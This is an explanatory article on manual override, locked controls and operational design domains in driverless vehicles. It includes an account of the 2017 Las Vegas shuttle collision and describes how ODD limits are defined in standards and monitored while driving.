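# Manual override and locked controls in driverless vehicles and their operational design domains

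## What do manual override, locked controls and operational design domain mean?

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software, instead of a person, do the driving for part or all of a trip. The term covers passenger cars with an automated mode for motorways, city robotaxis, and low-speed shuttles on short fixed routes. These vehicles differ in what a person aboard can do once the automation is running. Some have an ordinary steering wheel and pedals that work at any moment. In others, the wheel has no effect, the only manual controller is in a closed compartment, or there is no manual controller. The vehicles also differ in where they can run, since makers build them for particular roads, speeds and weather, a set of conditions called the operational design domain (ODD). Manual override means any action a person takes to replace, stop or change what the automation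 is doing. Locked controls are driving controls that exist but that nobody aboard can readily use during automated driving.

Most of this vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016 from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The standard is voluntary, but regulators borrow its definitions.

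### The driving task and the levels of automation

SAE International defines the driving task as everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, signals and horn. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform this whole task continuously. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS because it acts only momentarily and does not change the driver's job.

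SAE International sorts automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. Only Levels 3, 4 and 5 involve an ADS. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises it throughout, watching the road and dealing with whatever the system misses. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are examples, according to a news report that Slashdot quoted in January 2026. In China, 70.5 percent of new passenger cars had Level 2 systems by July 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026).

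At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, and the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road but must stay ready to take over. In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models, including BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S. People's Daily Online reports that a pilot fleet began running on set routes in Beijing in January 2026 and had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October.

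A Level 4 ADS also handles its own failures, but only within a limited ODD, and everyone aboard is a passenger. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz has begun trials of a Level 4 robotaxi, based on its S-Class, on public roads in Abu Dhabi. The driverless service on the Las Vegas Strip also appears to be Level 4. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, described it as newly live at the start of December. Level 5, which no vehicle in service has reached, removes the ODD limit, so the ADS would have to cope wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive.

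### Who responds when something fails

At Level 3, unlike Level 4, a human must respond when a component breaks or the vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD. SAE International calls this response "fallback".

If a radar sensor fails in a Level 3 car, the ADS issues a transition demand, a request that the person take over (SAE International's term is "request to intervene"). It then keeps driving, more slowly, for at least several seconds. The person takes the wheel and either drives on or stops the car. The person also has to react to obvious mechanical failures, even without an alert. For example, they would notice a burst tyre because it pulls the car to one side. Some Level 3 systems can pull on to a clear hard shoulder by themselves, but they remain Level 3 if they cannot do so in every situation within their ODD.

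At Level 4 the duty passes to the ADS. If one of its computing modules fails, a backup module takes over and the ADS brings the vehicle to a stop. A car with a Level 4 motorway feature may still alert the person in the driver's seat that the motorway is ending. If that person is asleep, the ADS still has to stop the car safely.

A level describes the feature in use, so one car can offer Level 2 on some roads and Level 3 on others. The maker assigns the level by what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could establish it conclusively. A Level 4 prototype therefore counts as Level 4 even while a safety driver at the controls watches the road, ready to intervene. The label is also easy to misuse in advertising. Deng Chenghao is chairman of Deepal, the Changan brand whose SL03 was the other model China approved. In October 2026 he complained that many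 firms had been skirting the rules by calling their products "L3-level", according to IT之家's *首批L3级自动驾驶“证”规军，深蓝SL03汽车“小蓝灯”持证上岗* (2026). Deng has an obvious commercial interest in this complaint, but it is consistent with how the levels work.

### The operational design domain and the minimal risk condition

SAE International defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These can include the type of road, the place, the speed, the weather, the time of day, the traffic, and details such as visible lane markings. The two approved Chinese cars give a compact example. IT之家 lists their limits at approval:

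- The Arcfox could drive itself within a single lane, at up to 80 km/h, on named stretches of three Beijing expressways.
- The Deepal could do so within a single lane, in congested traffic, at up to 50 km/h, on named roads in Chongqing.

All the conditions have to hold at once. An Arcfox doing 70 km/h is inside its limits on a listed stretch but outside them on an unlisted expressway, however good the road is.

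A list of this kind combines the ODD, which is what the maker designed for, with the roads the ministry permits. Either can change without the other. China widened its Level 3 pilots to six cities in July 2026, according to *数智导刊* (2026) in the newspaper China Economic Times (中国经济时报). BYD, another Chinese maker, now has a permit to test Level 3 driving at up to 120 km/h (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026). Makers also set the ODD's limits partly for business reasons, and tight limits are a commercial disadvantage. S&P Global (2026) describes Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, as constrained by conditions and geography even after its top speed in Germany rose to 95 km/h. Mercedes has dropped it from the updated S-Class.

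The automation level determines whether the driver or the system keeps the vehicle inside its ODD. At Level 2, the driver decides when it is appropriate to use the system. Level 3 and 4 systems have to monitor their own limits and prevent engagement outside them. A brief lapse in the required conditions need not count as leaving the ODD. For example, if lane markings fade for a short stretch, an ADS may continue by following its map or the car ahead, and issue a transition demand only if the markings stay hidden.

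When a trip cannot or should not continue, the goal is a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The driving that gets the vehicle there is the minimal risk manoeuvre. The vehicle may pull onto the hard shoulder, return to the depot or stop in its lane, depending on what has failed and what surrounds it. If a Level 3 user ignores a transition demand, or a total power loss disables the ADS, a separate vehicle function may bring the vehicle to a controlled halt in its path. SAE International distinguishes this "failure mitigation strategy", a last resort outside the ADS, from a minimal risk manoeuvre.

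### Four cabin designs

A vehicle's automation level determines whether anyone needs to drive, but not whether anyone can. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language glossary, describes some trips on which "you will not need to drive for any reason" but may if you want, and others on which you are not allowed to. Which applies depends largely on the cabin.

In the most familiar type of cabin, the controls are always usable. Every Level 2 car has this type, because the system must disengage as soon as the driver asks. In practice, a Level 3 car with its fallback user aboard does too, since a person who must take over within seconds needs a working wheel. However, SAE International allows for a Level 3 vehicle whose fallback user is remote. Some dual-mode vehicles, which either an ADS or a person aboard can drive for a complete trip, also keep their controls usable throughout.

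Other vehicles have a wheel and pedals that are disabled or resist input while the ADS drives. SAE International allows for vehicles whose controls do not work in normal operation. It also lets a Level 4 ADS delay a handover the user requests. In a tight curve, for instance, the ADS might give up the steering gradually, as the person's grip on the wheel shows that they are fully engaged.

Controls can also be stored out of reach. The shuttle that collided with a lorry in Las Vegas in 2017 had a hand-held controller stored this way. Someone can use such a controller to move the vehicle around a depot or past an obstacle, but they have to fetch it first.

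Finally, some vehicles, such as the robotaxi made by the US company Zoox, have no driving controls. Passengers may still have an emergency stop, a button or lever that halts the vehicle without letting them steer it.

The borders between these designs are not always clear. US federal rules depend on what counts as "manually operated driving controls", which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, defines in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026). The controls must let an occupant manipulate steering or speed in real time and on a sustained basis, and they must be positioned so that an occupant can use them, whether or not anyone is doing so. An emergency stop does not meet the first requirement, and a controller in a locked compartment arguably does not meet the second, although a person can drive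 with it once it is out. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the Cybercab, in commercial use in Austin since September 2026, as lacking "permanently attached" conventional controls, which does not rule out controls that staff attach when they need them.

### The powers inside the word "override"

SAE International discourages saying that a driver "has control", because engineers, lawyers and the public mean different things by it. "Override" is similarly ambiguous because it covers at least five powers, and a person can have one without the others.

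Stopping the vehicle is the simplest power and the one designers most often give to passengers. Sounding the horn is a separate power that is easy to overlook, but a passenger may need it if another driver reverses towards the stopped vehicle. Authorising a manoeuvre means giving the ADS advice or permission while it continues to do the driving. Doing this from a distance is called remote assistance. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle halts before an object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the ADS to proceed. Steering, together with real-time braking and acceleration, is driving in the full sense, and doing it from a distance is called remote driving. Moving a stopped vehicle uses the same controls, but at low speed and over a short distance, and operators may allow it where they would not allow steering in traffic.

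NHTSA (2025) drew these distinctions in a letter permitting Zoox to demonstrate its robotaxi. Remote staff must be ready at all times to make a vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over. Either they or the ADS must be able to sound a horn. Remote staff may assist the ADS, but may drive the vehicle remotely only for recovery, repositioning and similar short operations.

Emergency responders are the hardest group to classify. A police officer who tells vehicles over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign changes the conditions that the ADS must respond to, but is not a remote driver in SAE International's terms. A vehicle's response depends on whether the ADS can recognise the instruction.

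The table shows who can hold each power if the vehicle provides the means, though the law or the operator may restrict those powers. An attendant here is someone who supervises a shuttle from on board without sitting at conventional controls.

| Power | Passenger | Attendant or safety driver | Remote staff | Emergency responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the vehicle | Yes, with an emergency stop or usable brake | Yes | Yes, over a working data link | By a signal the ADS recognises, or through remote staff |
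| Sound the horn | Only at usable controls | Safety driver: yes. Attendant: if there is a button | Yes, if the design includes it | Only at usable controls |
| Authorise a manoeuvre | Only if the ADS offers the choice | Yes, if the ADS offers the choice | Yes, as remote assistance | By direction, if the ADS recognises it |
| Steer in traffic | Only at usable controls | Safety driver: yes. Attendant: only with a controller to hand | Only by remote driving | Only at usable controls |
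| Move a stopped vehicle | Only at usable controls | Safety driver: yes. Attendant: after fetching any stored controller | By remote driving, or by sending a crew | At usable controls, or with the operator's help |

### Why a control can both rescue and harm

The case for giving people a working control is that an ADS can be wrong or miss something a person notices. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to hand over control when the person asks, because the person may feel a broken suspension part that the ADS does not monitor.

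The argument against manual controls is that people make mistakes too, and controls let those mistakes affect how the vehicle moves. SAE International notes that designers of Level 4 and 5 systems may bar users from taking over in order to reduce crash risk. Its example is a fast-moving convoy with small gaps between vehicles, where a person who took the wheel might not be able to drive safely. Gear selectors carry the same kind of risk. US rules require vehicles to display the selected gear because drivers who mistake it can accelerate unexpectedly and crash. NHTSA proposes to drop this requirement for vehicles without driving controls, since nobody aboard could make that mistake.

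The timing of handovers makes the problem worse. Experts told 中国经济时报 that a Level 3 system tends to request a takeover when it has reached the limit of its ability and traffic is most complex, which is also when the driver is paying the least attention to the road. A driver who needs the manual controls at that moment is therefore less prepared to use them well.

Removing the controls prevents driver errors, but it also leaves no one in the vehicle able to correct a problem, such as by moving it after it stops in a bad place. NHTSA therefore required Zoox to keep staff available to travel to any of its robotaxis, with a means of taking control and moving it somewhere safe.

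## What happened when a shuttle's controller was stored out of reach?

On 8 November 2017, a lorry in Las Vegas reversed slowly into a driverless shuttle that had stopped behind it. The shuttle's manual controller was in a closed compartment, and the attendant could only wave at the lorry driver. No one was injured, and both vehicles stayed in service. The fullest account is *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (July 2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport crashes but does not regulate vehicles.

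The shuttle was carrying the public for the first time that day. Keolis North America, a public transport company, ran it in a year-long pilot with the city and the American Automobile Association (AAA), which sponsored the vehicle. According to the NTSB, this was the first US pilot to put such a shuttle in live traffic and open it to the public. The shuttle had carried 32,827 riders by the end of the pilot.

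### The stop buttons and the controller

The vehicle was an Arma, a 15-person battery-powered shuttle made by the French company Navya. It had no steering wheel or pedals, and either end could serve as the front. At the time, its top permitted speed was 25 km/h.

The ADS could drive only along a path the team had mapped in advance. The planners chose a loop of about 1 km with right turns only, which reduced conflicts with oncoming traffic. The shuttle could not leave this path even to pass a stopped car, so the attendant had to take over, steer around it, return to the path and switch the automation back on.

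The shuttle had two emergency stop buttons, one on each side of the window opposite the doors. Pressing either one cut the motor, applied three types of brake and set the hazard lights flashing.

Everything else required the hand-held controller. Pressing its "operator presence" button put the shuttle into manual mode, which let the attendant steer and move it. Letting go of a central button applied the emergency brake, so the shuttle would stop if the attendant dropped the controller. Attendants routinely used the controller to load the shuttle on to a tow truck, move it around the yard and park it. Before the crash, the controller was stored during trips in an enclosed space at one end of the passenger compartment.

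| Action | Emergency stop button | Hand-held controller |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the shuttle | Yes | Yes |
| Turn on the hazard lights | Yes | Yes |
| Sound the horn | No | Yes |
| Steer | No | Yes |
| Reverse | No | Yes |
| Switch back to automated driving | No | Yes |

The attendant could also call Navya's control centre in Lyon by intercom. Staff there could watch the shuttle's data and camera images, but they did not drive it remotely because the network delay made that unsafe.

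### From detection to impact

Shortly after noon, the lorry driver was reversing a tractor and a 38-foot (11.6 m) trailer into an alley off South 6th Street. He had been delivering downtown for at least 15 years. He told investigators that he saw the shuttle turn into the street, knew it was automated, and assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. He then looked left and waited for a pedestrian to clear the alley. When he looked back to the right, his lorry hit the shuttle.

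The distances come from Navya's own incident report, which the NTSB found consistent with recordings from the shuttle's cameras and from a separate camera that Keolis had installed:

- At 45 m, the shuttle's sensors detected the lorry, and they tracked it from then on.
- At 30 m, the shuttle began to slow down.
- At 3.1 m, with the shuttle moving at less than 1 km/h, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button.
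- Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's right front tyre struck it.

The NTSB does not explain why the first figure differs from the 40 m range it gives for the shuttle's laser sensors in ideal conditions. The difference has little bearing on the outcome, since the shuttle had ample room to stop.

Navya had programmed the shuttle to halt 3 m from any obstacle. When the attendant pressed the button, the shuttle was about 10 cm short of that point and almost stationary. Pressing it was a sensible precaution, but it probably made little difference to where the shuttle stopped.

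During the 11 seconds, the attendant and passengers waved at the lorry driver. The attendant also struck the window with his palm, hard enough to trigger Keolis's camera. A passenger said the driver could not see them. Investigators later placed objects of the shuttle's size next to the lorry and found that parts of them were visible from the driver's seat, through the windows and in the mirrors. The driver could therefore have seen part of the shuttle, but was paying attention to the other side.

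Jeff Zurschmeide, a journalist aboard, described the collision in Digital Trends' *I was on the self-driving bus that crashed in Vegas*. The lorry approached so slowly that he had time to take photographs. He saw about 20 feet (6 m) of empty street behind the shuttle. He thought most human drivers would have reversed into that space or at least sounded the horn. He suggested giving the attendant a horn, apparently unaware that the controller had one.

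### The probable cause and the attendant's part in it

On the day of the crash, city officials wrote that the shuttle "did what it was supposed to do", as reported by Vanian (2017) in *Self-Driving Bus Crashes on its First Day in Las Vegas*. This accurately describes the ADS, which detected the lorry, slowed and stopped as Navya had programmed it to, but does not address whether the attendant had adequate means to respond once stopping was not enough.

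The NTSB identified the probable cause as the lorry driver's reversing into the alley and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away for him to finish. It named one contributing factor, which was that the attendant was not "in a position to take manual control" when the emergency came. The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability, but police had separately cited the driver for backing into a one-way alley meant only for exiting traffic. The NTSB made no new safety recommendations, as the Associated Press (2019) noted in *Feds*.

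A commentator in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking objected to the finding, complaining that lorry drivers might now be partly responsible for any encounter with a driverless vehicle. The commentator did not mention the citation, but the complaint does point to a weakness in the analysis. The driver's expectation is half of the probable cause, and whether it was reasonable depends partly on the shuttle's 3 m stopping distance, which Navya chose. The NTSB reports this distance but does not list it as a factor. A larger gap would have given the driver more room, although nobody established how much he needed.

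Operators can also tell other drivers what to expect. Mcity (2018), a research partnership at the University of Michigan, began running two Navya shuttles on campus roads seven months after the Las Vegas crash. It briefed the university's bus drivers on how the shuttles behaved and warned them in training videos not to follow too closely, because the shuttles can stop quickly. Such briefings work best with a known group of local drivers. The Las Vegas lorry driver had seen the shuttle on test runs, but never on South 6th Street.

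The attendant told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode to move the shuttle but had very little time. He added that manual mode was not designed or intended for emergencies, which the NTSB said matched the policy of his employer, Keolis. The controller was stored in a compartment, so both its location and this policy made it harder for him to sound the horn. He had driven 40-foot motorcoaches for about three years, held a commercial licence and had trained on the shuttle with Navya's engineers.

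After the crash, Keolis told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout. This addressed access, but the NTSB does not mention any change to the policy on when to use manual mode or any new emergency training. An attendant who has the controller but still thinks of it as a tool for parking may lose several seconds deciding whether to use it.

Mcity put more emphasis on manual driving and expected its attendants, whom it called safety conductors, to drive the shuttle to safety when it met something it could not handle. Each conductor had at least three two-hour sessions on the hand-held unit at a closed test site, followed by at least four on automated operation. An Mcity trainer and a Navya expert both had to approve conductors before they trained on the route. Conductors then practised manual driving at least once a quarter. Mcity's list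 of manual skills covers getting around obstacles, positioning the shuttle, stopping, turning and parallel parking, but includes no drill for backing away from an approaching vehicle. Conductors also learned emergency procedures.

### Could the attendant have acted in 11 seconds?

The NTSB found that the lack of easy access to the controller limited the attendant's ability to take actions such as sounding the horn. It did not report measuring how long it would take to fetch the controller. It also did not find that the attendant could have prevented the collision, so any answer about whether the attendant could have done so is an inference.

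To move the shuttle, the attendant would have had to complete these steps:

1. Realise that the lorry was not going to stop.
2. Reach the compartment, open it and take out the controller.
3. Reset the emergency stop button.
4. Put the shuttle into manual mode.
5. Check that the street behind was clear, then reverse.

The best evidence on the second and third steps is Navya's (2019) owner's manual for its Autonom shuttle. It dates from 14 months after the crash, so the 2017 vehicle may have differed. In the later model, the controller was in a compartment behind a panel held on by four screws. After an emergency stop, the operator had to reset the button, wait a few seconds and then take the shuttle out of stand-by mode. Navya also instructed operators to make sure the situation was safe before resetting the button, which does not suit a case where staying put is the danger.

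If the 2017 shuttle had the same screwed panel, the attendant could not realistically have retrieved the controller in 11 seconds. If the compartment opened easily, he might have reached the horn just before impact. He probably still could not have moved the shuttle, because he would also have had to reset the stop button and wait.

If he had already been holding the controller, he could probably have sounded the horn within a second or two. This assumes the horn worked while the emergency stop was engaged, which the NTSB does not specify. A horn was more likely than waving to alert a driver who was looking the other way. The driver described his hearing as good, but it is impossible to know whether he would have understood the sound and braked in time.

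It is harder to judge whether reversing would have helped. The lorry covered roughly 3 m in 11 seconds, an average of about 1 km/h, so each metre the shuttle reversed would have gained nearly four seconds. If Zurschmeide was right about the 6 m of clear street, using all of it would have gained more than 20 seconds. His figure is only a rough estimate, and he also put the shuttle's speed at about 20 mph (32 km/h), which is above its permitted maximum. Even a short retreat might have given the driver time to look right again. Steering around the lorry was less promising because the roadway was only 14 feet (4.3 m) wide, according to the NTSB.

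The attendant had somewhat more than 11 seconds, counting from when the shuttle began to slow. Braking steadily from 30 m to the 3 m stopping point would have taken nearly eight seconds even from the shuttle's permitted maximum speed, and the actual time was probably longer because the shuttle normally ran well below that. With the controller in hand, the attendant could have used those seconds to take over without pressing the stop button, which would have avoided the reset. But he had little reason to take over then, because a shuttle slowing behind a lorry is normal, and the need to reverse became clear only when the lorry kept coming.

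There may also have been another way to sound the horn. In Navya's 2019 model, the operator could sound it from the cabin's touch screen, and the ADS sounded it automatically every ten seconds while an obstacle blocked the shuttle. The NTSB describes neither function on the 2017 vehicle. Its investigators heard an "auditory signal" on the recording before the impact but did not identify the source. It could have been the lorry's reversing alarm, which was working when they inspected it four days later.

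At most, the evidence suggests that an accessible controller would have given the attendant a good chance of warning the driver and some chance of moving the shuttle away. It does not show that the controller would have prevented the collision.

### What Keolis had told the authorities

The shuttle did not meet all the federal safety standards because it had no conventional driving controls, so Keolis applied to NHTSA on 3 August 2017 for permission to import it temporarily. According to the NTSB, Keolis told NHTSA that the shuttle was fully equipped for manual use and that trained "drivers", meaning the attendants, would be aboard whenever it was operating and in a position to take control if needed.

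NHTSA approved the import on 18 September for testing and demonstration. Keolis had to follow state and city requirements, put warning labels on the vehicle, and report any crash or near miss within 24 hours. None of the conditions the NTSB lists covered where to keep the controller.

Most of what Keolis had described was true on the day of the crash. A trained attendant was aboard, and the shuttle had a manual mode. The claim that the attendant was in a position to take control is harder to defend. It was true for stopping the shuttle, since the buttons were within reach, and for a blocked path, where the attendant had time to fetch the controller, but not for an emergency that required sounding the horn or moving the shuttle quickly. The NTSB did not accuse Keolis of misleading NHTSA, but the contributing factor it identified contradicts Keolis's assurance almost word for word.

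Nevada law had a similar requirement, with a large exception. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A* requires a human operator in an autonomous vehicle to sit where they can take immediate manual control if the ADS fails or there is another emergency. A standing attendant whose controller was in a compartment would not meet that standard. However, the law allows a Level 4 or 5 vehicle to run with no operator aboard if the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition when its ADS fails. This exception came from the Nevada Legislature's *AB69* (2017), which took effect on 16 June, less than five months before the crash.

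Nevada's earlier rules were stricter. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012) normally required two people in a test vehicle, one of them seated with complete control of the steering, throttle and brakes. By late 2017, a vehicle that qualified for the exception needed no one on board. The Las Vegas shuttle had an attendant because Navya, AAA and the city insisted on it. The NTSB did not find that anyone had broken Nevada law. The exception also addresses the danger of the ADS failing, but the ADS was working on South 6th Street.

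### The licence's limits on place and weather

The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles issued Keolis a testing licence on 7 August 2017, five days after the company applied. The licence restricted the shuttle to urban areas. It excluded state and interstate highways, residential areas, unpaved or unmarked roads and "complex urban environments". Keolis could run the shuttle at night and in rain, but not in fog, snow or ice.

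The shuttle appears to have been within all these limits. South 6th Street is a straight, level asphalt street in the city centre, with a painted line between its lanes and a posted speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h). The shuttle was on its mapped path, and the collision happened at about 12:07 p.m., in clear weather and on a dry road.

The only doubtful term is "complex urban environment", which the NTSB does not define. A city-centre street with angled parking, an alley and delivery lorries might ordinarily be called complex. But NHTSA and the state both knew that the pilot was for public streets, and the NTSB concluded that Navya and Keolis had the approvals they needed. The licence restricted the types of road and weather in which the shuttle could operate, but did not rule out a lorry backing towards it, which is ordinary on a downtown delivery route.

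## How is an operational design domain written down and checked while driving?

To keep an ADS within its ODD, its maker has to define the limits precisely enough for a computer to check them. A computer can't check a phrase such as "complex urban environments", from the Nevada licence for the Las Vegas shuttle, because it includes nothing measurable. Standards bodies have drawn up common lists of conditions, mostly with units, that makers can use to write their definitions.

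The international list is *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually called ISO 34503, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO still lists the first edition, published in August 2023, as current. The list grew out of a British specification, PAS 1883, whose first edition was Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). The current edition of PAS 1883, the British Standards Institution's *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025), is now a guide to applying the ISO standard, with extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users.

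Both documents cover Levels 3 and 4. Neither sets requirements for monitoring conditions on the road, although the ISO document describes what monitoring is for. A manufacturer could therefore write an excellent ODD and still build a vehicle that is poor at detecting when it has left that domain.

A third standard, OpenODD, lets engineers store an ODD in a file as rules that software can read. They can also translate those rules into a spreadsheet for people to check. ASAM (2025), a standards association for vehicle testing, released OpenODD in April 2025.

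### Attributes and permitted values

ISO divides the conditions, which it calls attributes, into three classes. The example limits below come from Khastgir.

| Class | What it covers | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, road types, lanes, surfaces, junctions, tunnels, roadworks | At least two lanes, each at least 3.7 m wide |
| Environmental conditions | Wind, rain, snow, fog, dust, light, data and positioning signals | Rain up to 10 mm/h |
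| Dynamic elements | Other road users, traffic density, the vehicle's own speed | Pedestrians, cyclists and animals, but no motor vehicles |

Scenery means anything with a fixed location, even if its state changes. A lifting bridge is scenery whether it is open or closed. Khastgir also classes flooding and ice as scenery, as conditions of the road surface, but classes the rain that causes a flood as part of the environment.

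For each attribute, the maker states which values the ADS can handle and which it cannot. Khastgir gives the definition for an off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, part of the Capri project. The definition allowed spaces shared with pedestrians, wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, light or moderate snow, and driving by day or night. It excluded public roads, ice, flooding and potholes.

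The Capri definition, which exists as both a checklist and a text, also shows how easily gaps appear. The checklist permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the text permits both without mentioning depth. Neither version mentions fog, and a reader cannot tell whether it is acceptable unless the maker states a default for unlisted conditions. Excluding them by default is safer, but it makes the definition longer because the maker then has to list every harmless condition too.

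Under an ISO rule, if a maker names a broad attribute without qualification, the ODD includes every narrower attribute under it. An ODD that permits "rainfall" therefore permits a cloudburst, which Khastgir defines as more than 100 mm/h. If the ADS can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm/h, the definition must state that limit. If the maker names a zone, the ODD also includes everything inside it that the maker does not explicitly exclude.

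### Why combinations matter

A checklist with one row per attribute cannot express a limit on one attribute that depends on another. Khastgir gives the example of a system that can use motorways only when it is not raining. ISO's example is an ADS with a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. At 60 km/h in the rain, the vehicle is outside its ODD, even though the speed and the rain are each acceptable on their own.

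Conditions interact partly because several of them can degrade the same sensors. According to research reviewed in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), rain weakens the laser reflections from real objects and adds false ones. Darkness deprives cameras of light. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that the perception models' confidence fluctuated from moment to moment in one simulated night drive in heavy rain, without fog or cloud. A single case does not establish how much of the fluctuation came from the combination, but separate tests of rain and darkness would miss cases like it.

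Even a numerical limit can be hard to apply. Khastgir notes that rainfall can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, and that its effect on sensors may depend on the size of the drops as well as the total amount of water. A limit of 10 mm/h therefore means little unless it specifies the period and area over which rainfall is averaged. The rain at the vehicle may be much heavier than at the nearest weather station.

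### Limits set by the maker, the operator and the permit

An operator may limit the vehicle to a smaller area, fewer hours or better weather than its ODD allows, and a permit may add further restrictions. The vehicle can run only when the ODD, the operator's limits and the permit all allow it.

Suppose a maker designs a shuttle for rain up to 10 mm/h, by day or night. The operator runs it from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. and withdraws it when rain reaches 5 mm/h, and the permit forbids driving after dark. At 6 p.m. on a dry winter evening, the shuttle is within its ODD and its operating hours, but it is not allowed to run because it is already dark.

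Andreas Richter, an engineering programme manager at Volkswagen, told a 2026 seminar that the industry is not always clear about terms such as "ODD" and "service area", the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. The distinction between the ODD and other limits matters when somebody wants to change one. An operator can extend its hours overnight and can ask a regulator to amend a permit, but widening the ODD takes engineering and testing. The distinction also matters after an incident, because leaving the ODD is dangerous even where no rule forbids it, and a vehicle that breaches its permit may be breaking the law even if it is driving well.

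The operator usually decides whether to pause service for bad weather. On 23 November 2026, the US robotaxi company Waymo paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area because forecasters expected storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The pause took the cars off the road before the weather arrived but did not change what Waymo had designed them to do.

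ISO also uses the term "target operational domain" for the real conditions where a vehicle will run. If those conditions include fog but the ODD excludes it, the operator needs a plan for foggy days, and the vehicle needs a way to respond if fog forms during a trip.

### Monitoring, from measurement to response

The ADS begins monitoring by gathering current values from its cameras, laser sensors, positioning equipment and map, and perhaps from a weather service. Some limits concern the vehicle itself, and *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) gives the example of a minimum tyre pressure. In a trial, a safety driver or a dispatcher may do some of this monitoring instead.

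The ADS then compares these values with the ODD, including any rules that link one condition to another. Measurement error complicates this comparison. Suppose the limit for rain is 10 mm/h and the true rate can be up to 20 percent above the sensor's reading. A reading of 9 mm/h could then mean 10.8 mm/h of rain. To be confident of staying within the ODD, the ADS would have to act at a reading of about 8.3 mm/h.

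The drawback of such margins is that the vehicle responds to conditions it could have handled. False alarms also add up. If the ADS checks once a second for ten hours a day and wrongly detects an exit in one check out of a thousand, it will raise 36 false alarms a day.

When a reading hovers near a limit, the vehicle may cross the ODD boundary again and again. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), for example, describes a vehicle whose ODD ends when the delay on its data link exceeds 250 milliseconds. One remedy, which ISO permits, is to include time in the limit. An ODD could allow heavy rain for up to two minutes, for example. Engineers can also set a stricter threshold for resuming than for stopping, so that the vehicle does not restart after a small improvement and then stop again.

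An ADS has more time to respond if it predicts crossing an ODD limit instead of waiting until it happens. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* proposes forecasting each ODD variable a short time ahead and calculating the probability that it will pass its limit. A lower probability triggers a standard warning, and a higher one triggers a critical warning.

Suppose an ODD requires at least 15 m of visibility, and the ADS forecasts 20 m ten seconds from now, with a standard deviation of 5 m. If the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of visibility falling below 15 m is about 16 percent. If the ADS issues a standard warning at 10 percent and a critical warning at 50 percent, thresholds chosen here for illustration, this forecast would trigger the standard warning. A forecast of 15 m would raise the chance to 50 percent and trigger the critical warning.

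The result depends heavily on the forecasting model. One example in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* treats each variable as a random walk with measurement noise. Its central forecast is its estimate of the current level, and only the uncertainty grows for times further ahead. It would therefore give late warning of steadily thickening fog. A model that also estimates the trend would give an earlier warning, but a brief dip in visibility might distort its forecast.

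Finally, the ADS has to respond. Slowing down may be enough, if the ODD permits the conditions at a lower speed. A robotaxi may be able to take another route, which a shuttle on a single mapped loop cannot do. Otherwise, a Level 3 system issues a transition demand, and a Level 4 system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) separates these steps so that engineers can find evidence for each. In its example of an automated lorry that travels between freight depots, engineers must show that the lorry measures the conditions correctly, detects when they amount to an ODD exit, and starts the manoeuvre in response. The separation is useful because the whole response fails if any step fails. If each step works 99 times out of 100, independently of the others, the full sequence works only about 97 times out of 100.

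An undetected exit from the operational design domain may have no visible effect at first. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* gives the hypothetical case of an ADS that can still drive normally but can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. If a component then fails, whether the vehicle stops safely could depend on luck.

### What a map can settle and what the vehicle must perceive

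A map can show whether a street is inside the service area, how many lanes it has and where a tunnel begins. These features rarely change, so the ADS can check them along the whole route before it sets off. NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) promotes map data for this purpose. The association is an industry body with a format to promote, but the point is sound for fixed features, as long as the map is up to date and the vehicle can locate itself.

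A map cannot show whether there is fog on the road now. *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists other conditions that can interrupt a journey at short notice, including sudden ice, flooding, landslides, dirty or faded markings, and roadworks with special signals. It classes these as problems inside the ODD and treats reaching the ODD's limits separately. Another engineer might call the same fog an ODD exit. That depends on how the maker defined the ODD, but the vehicle has to detect the fog in either case.

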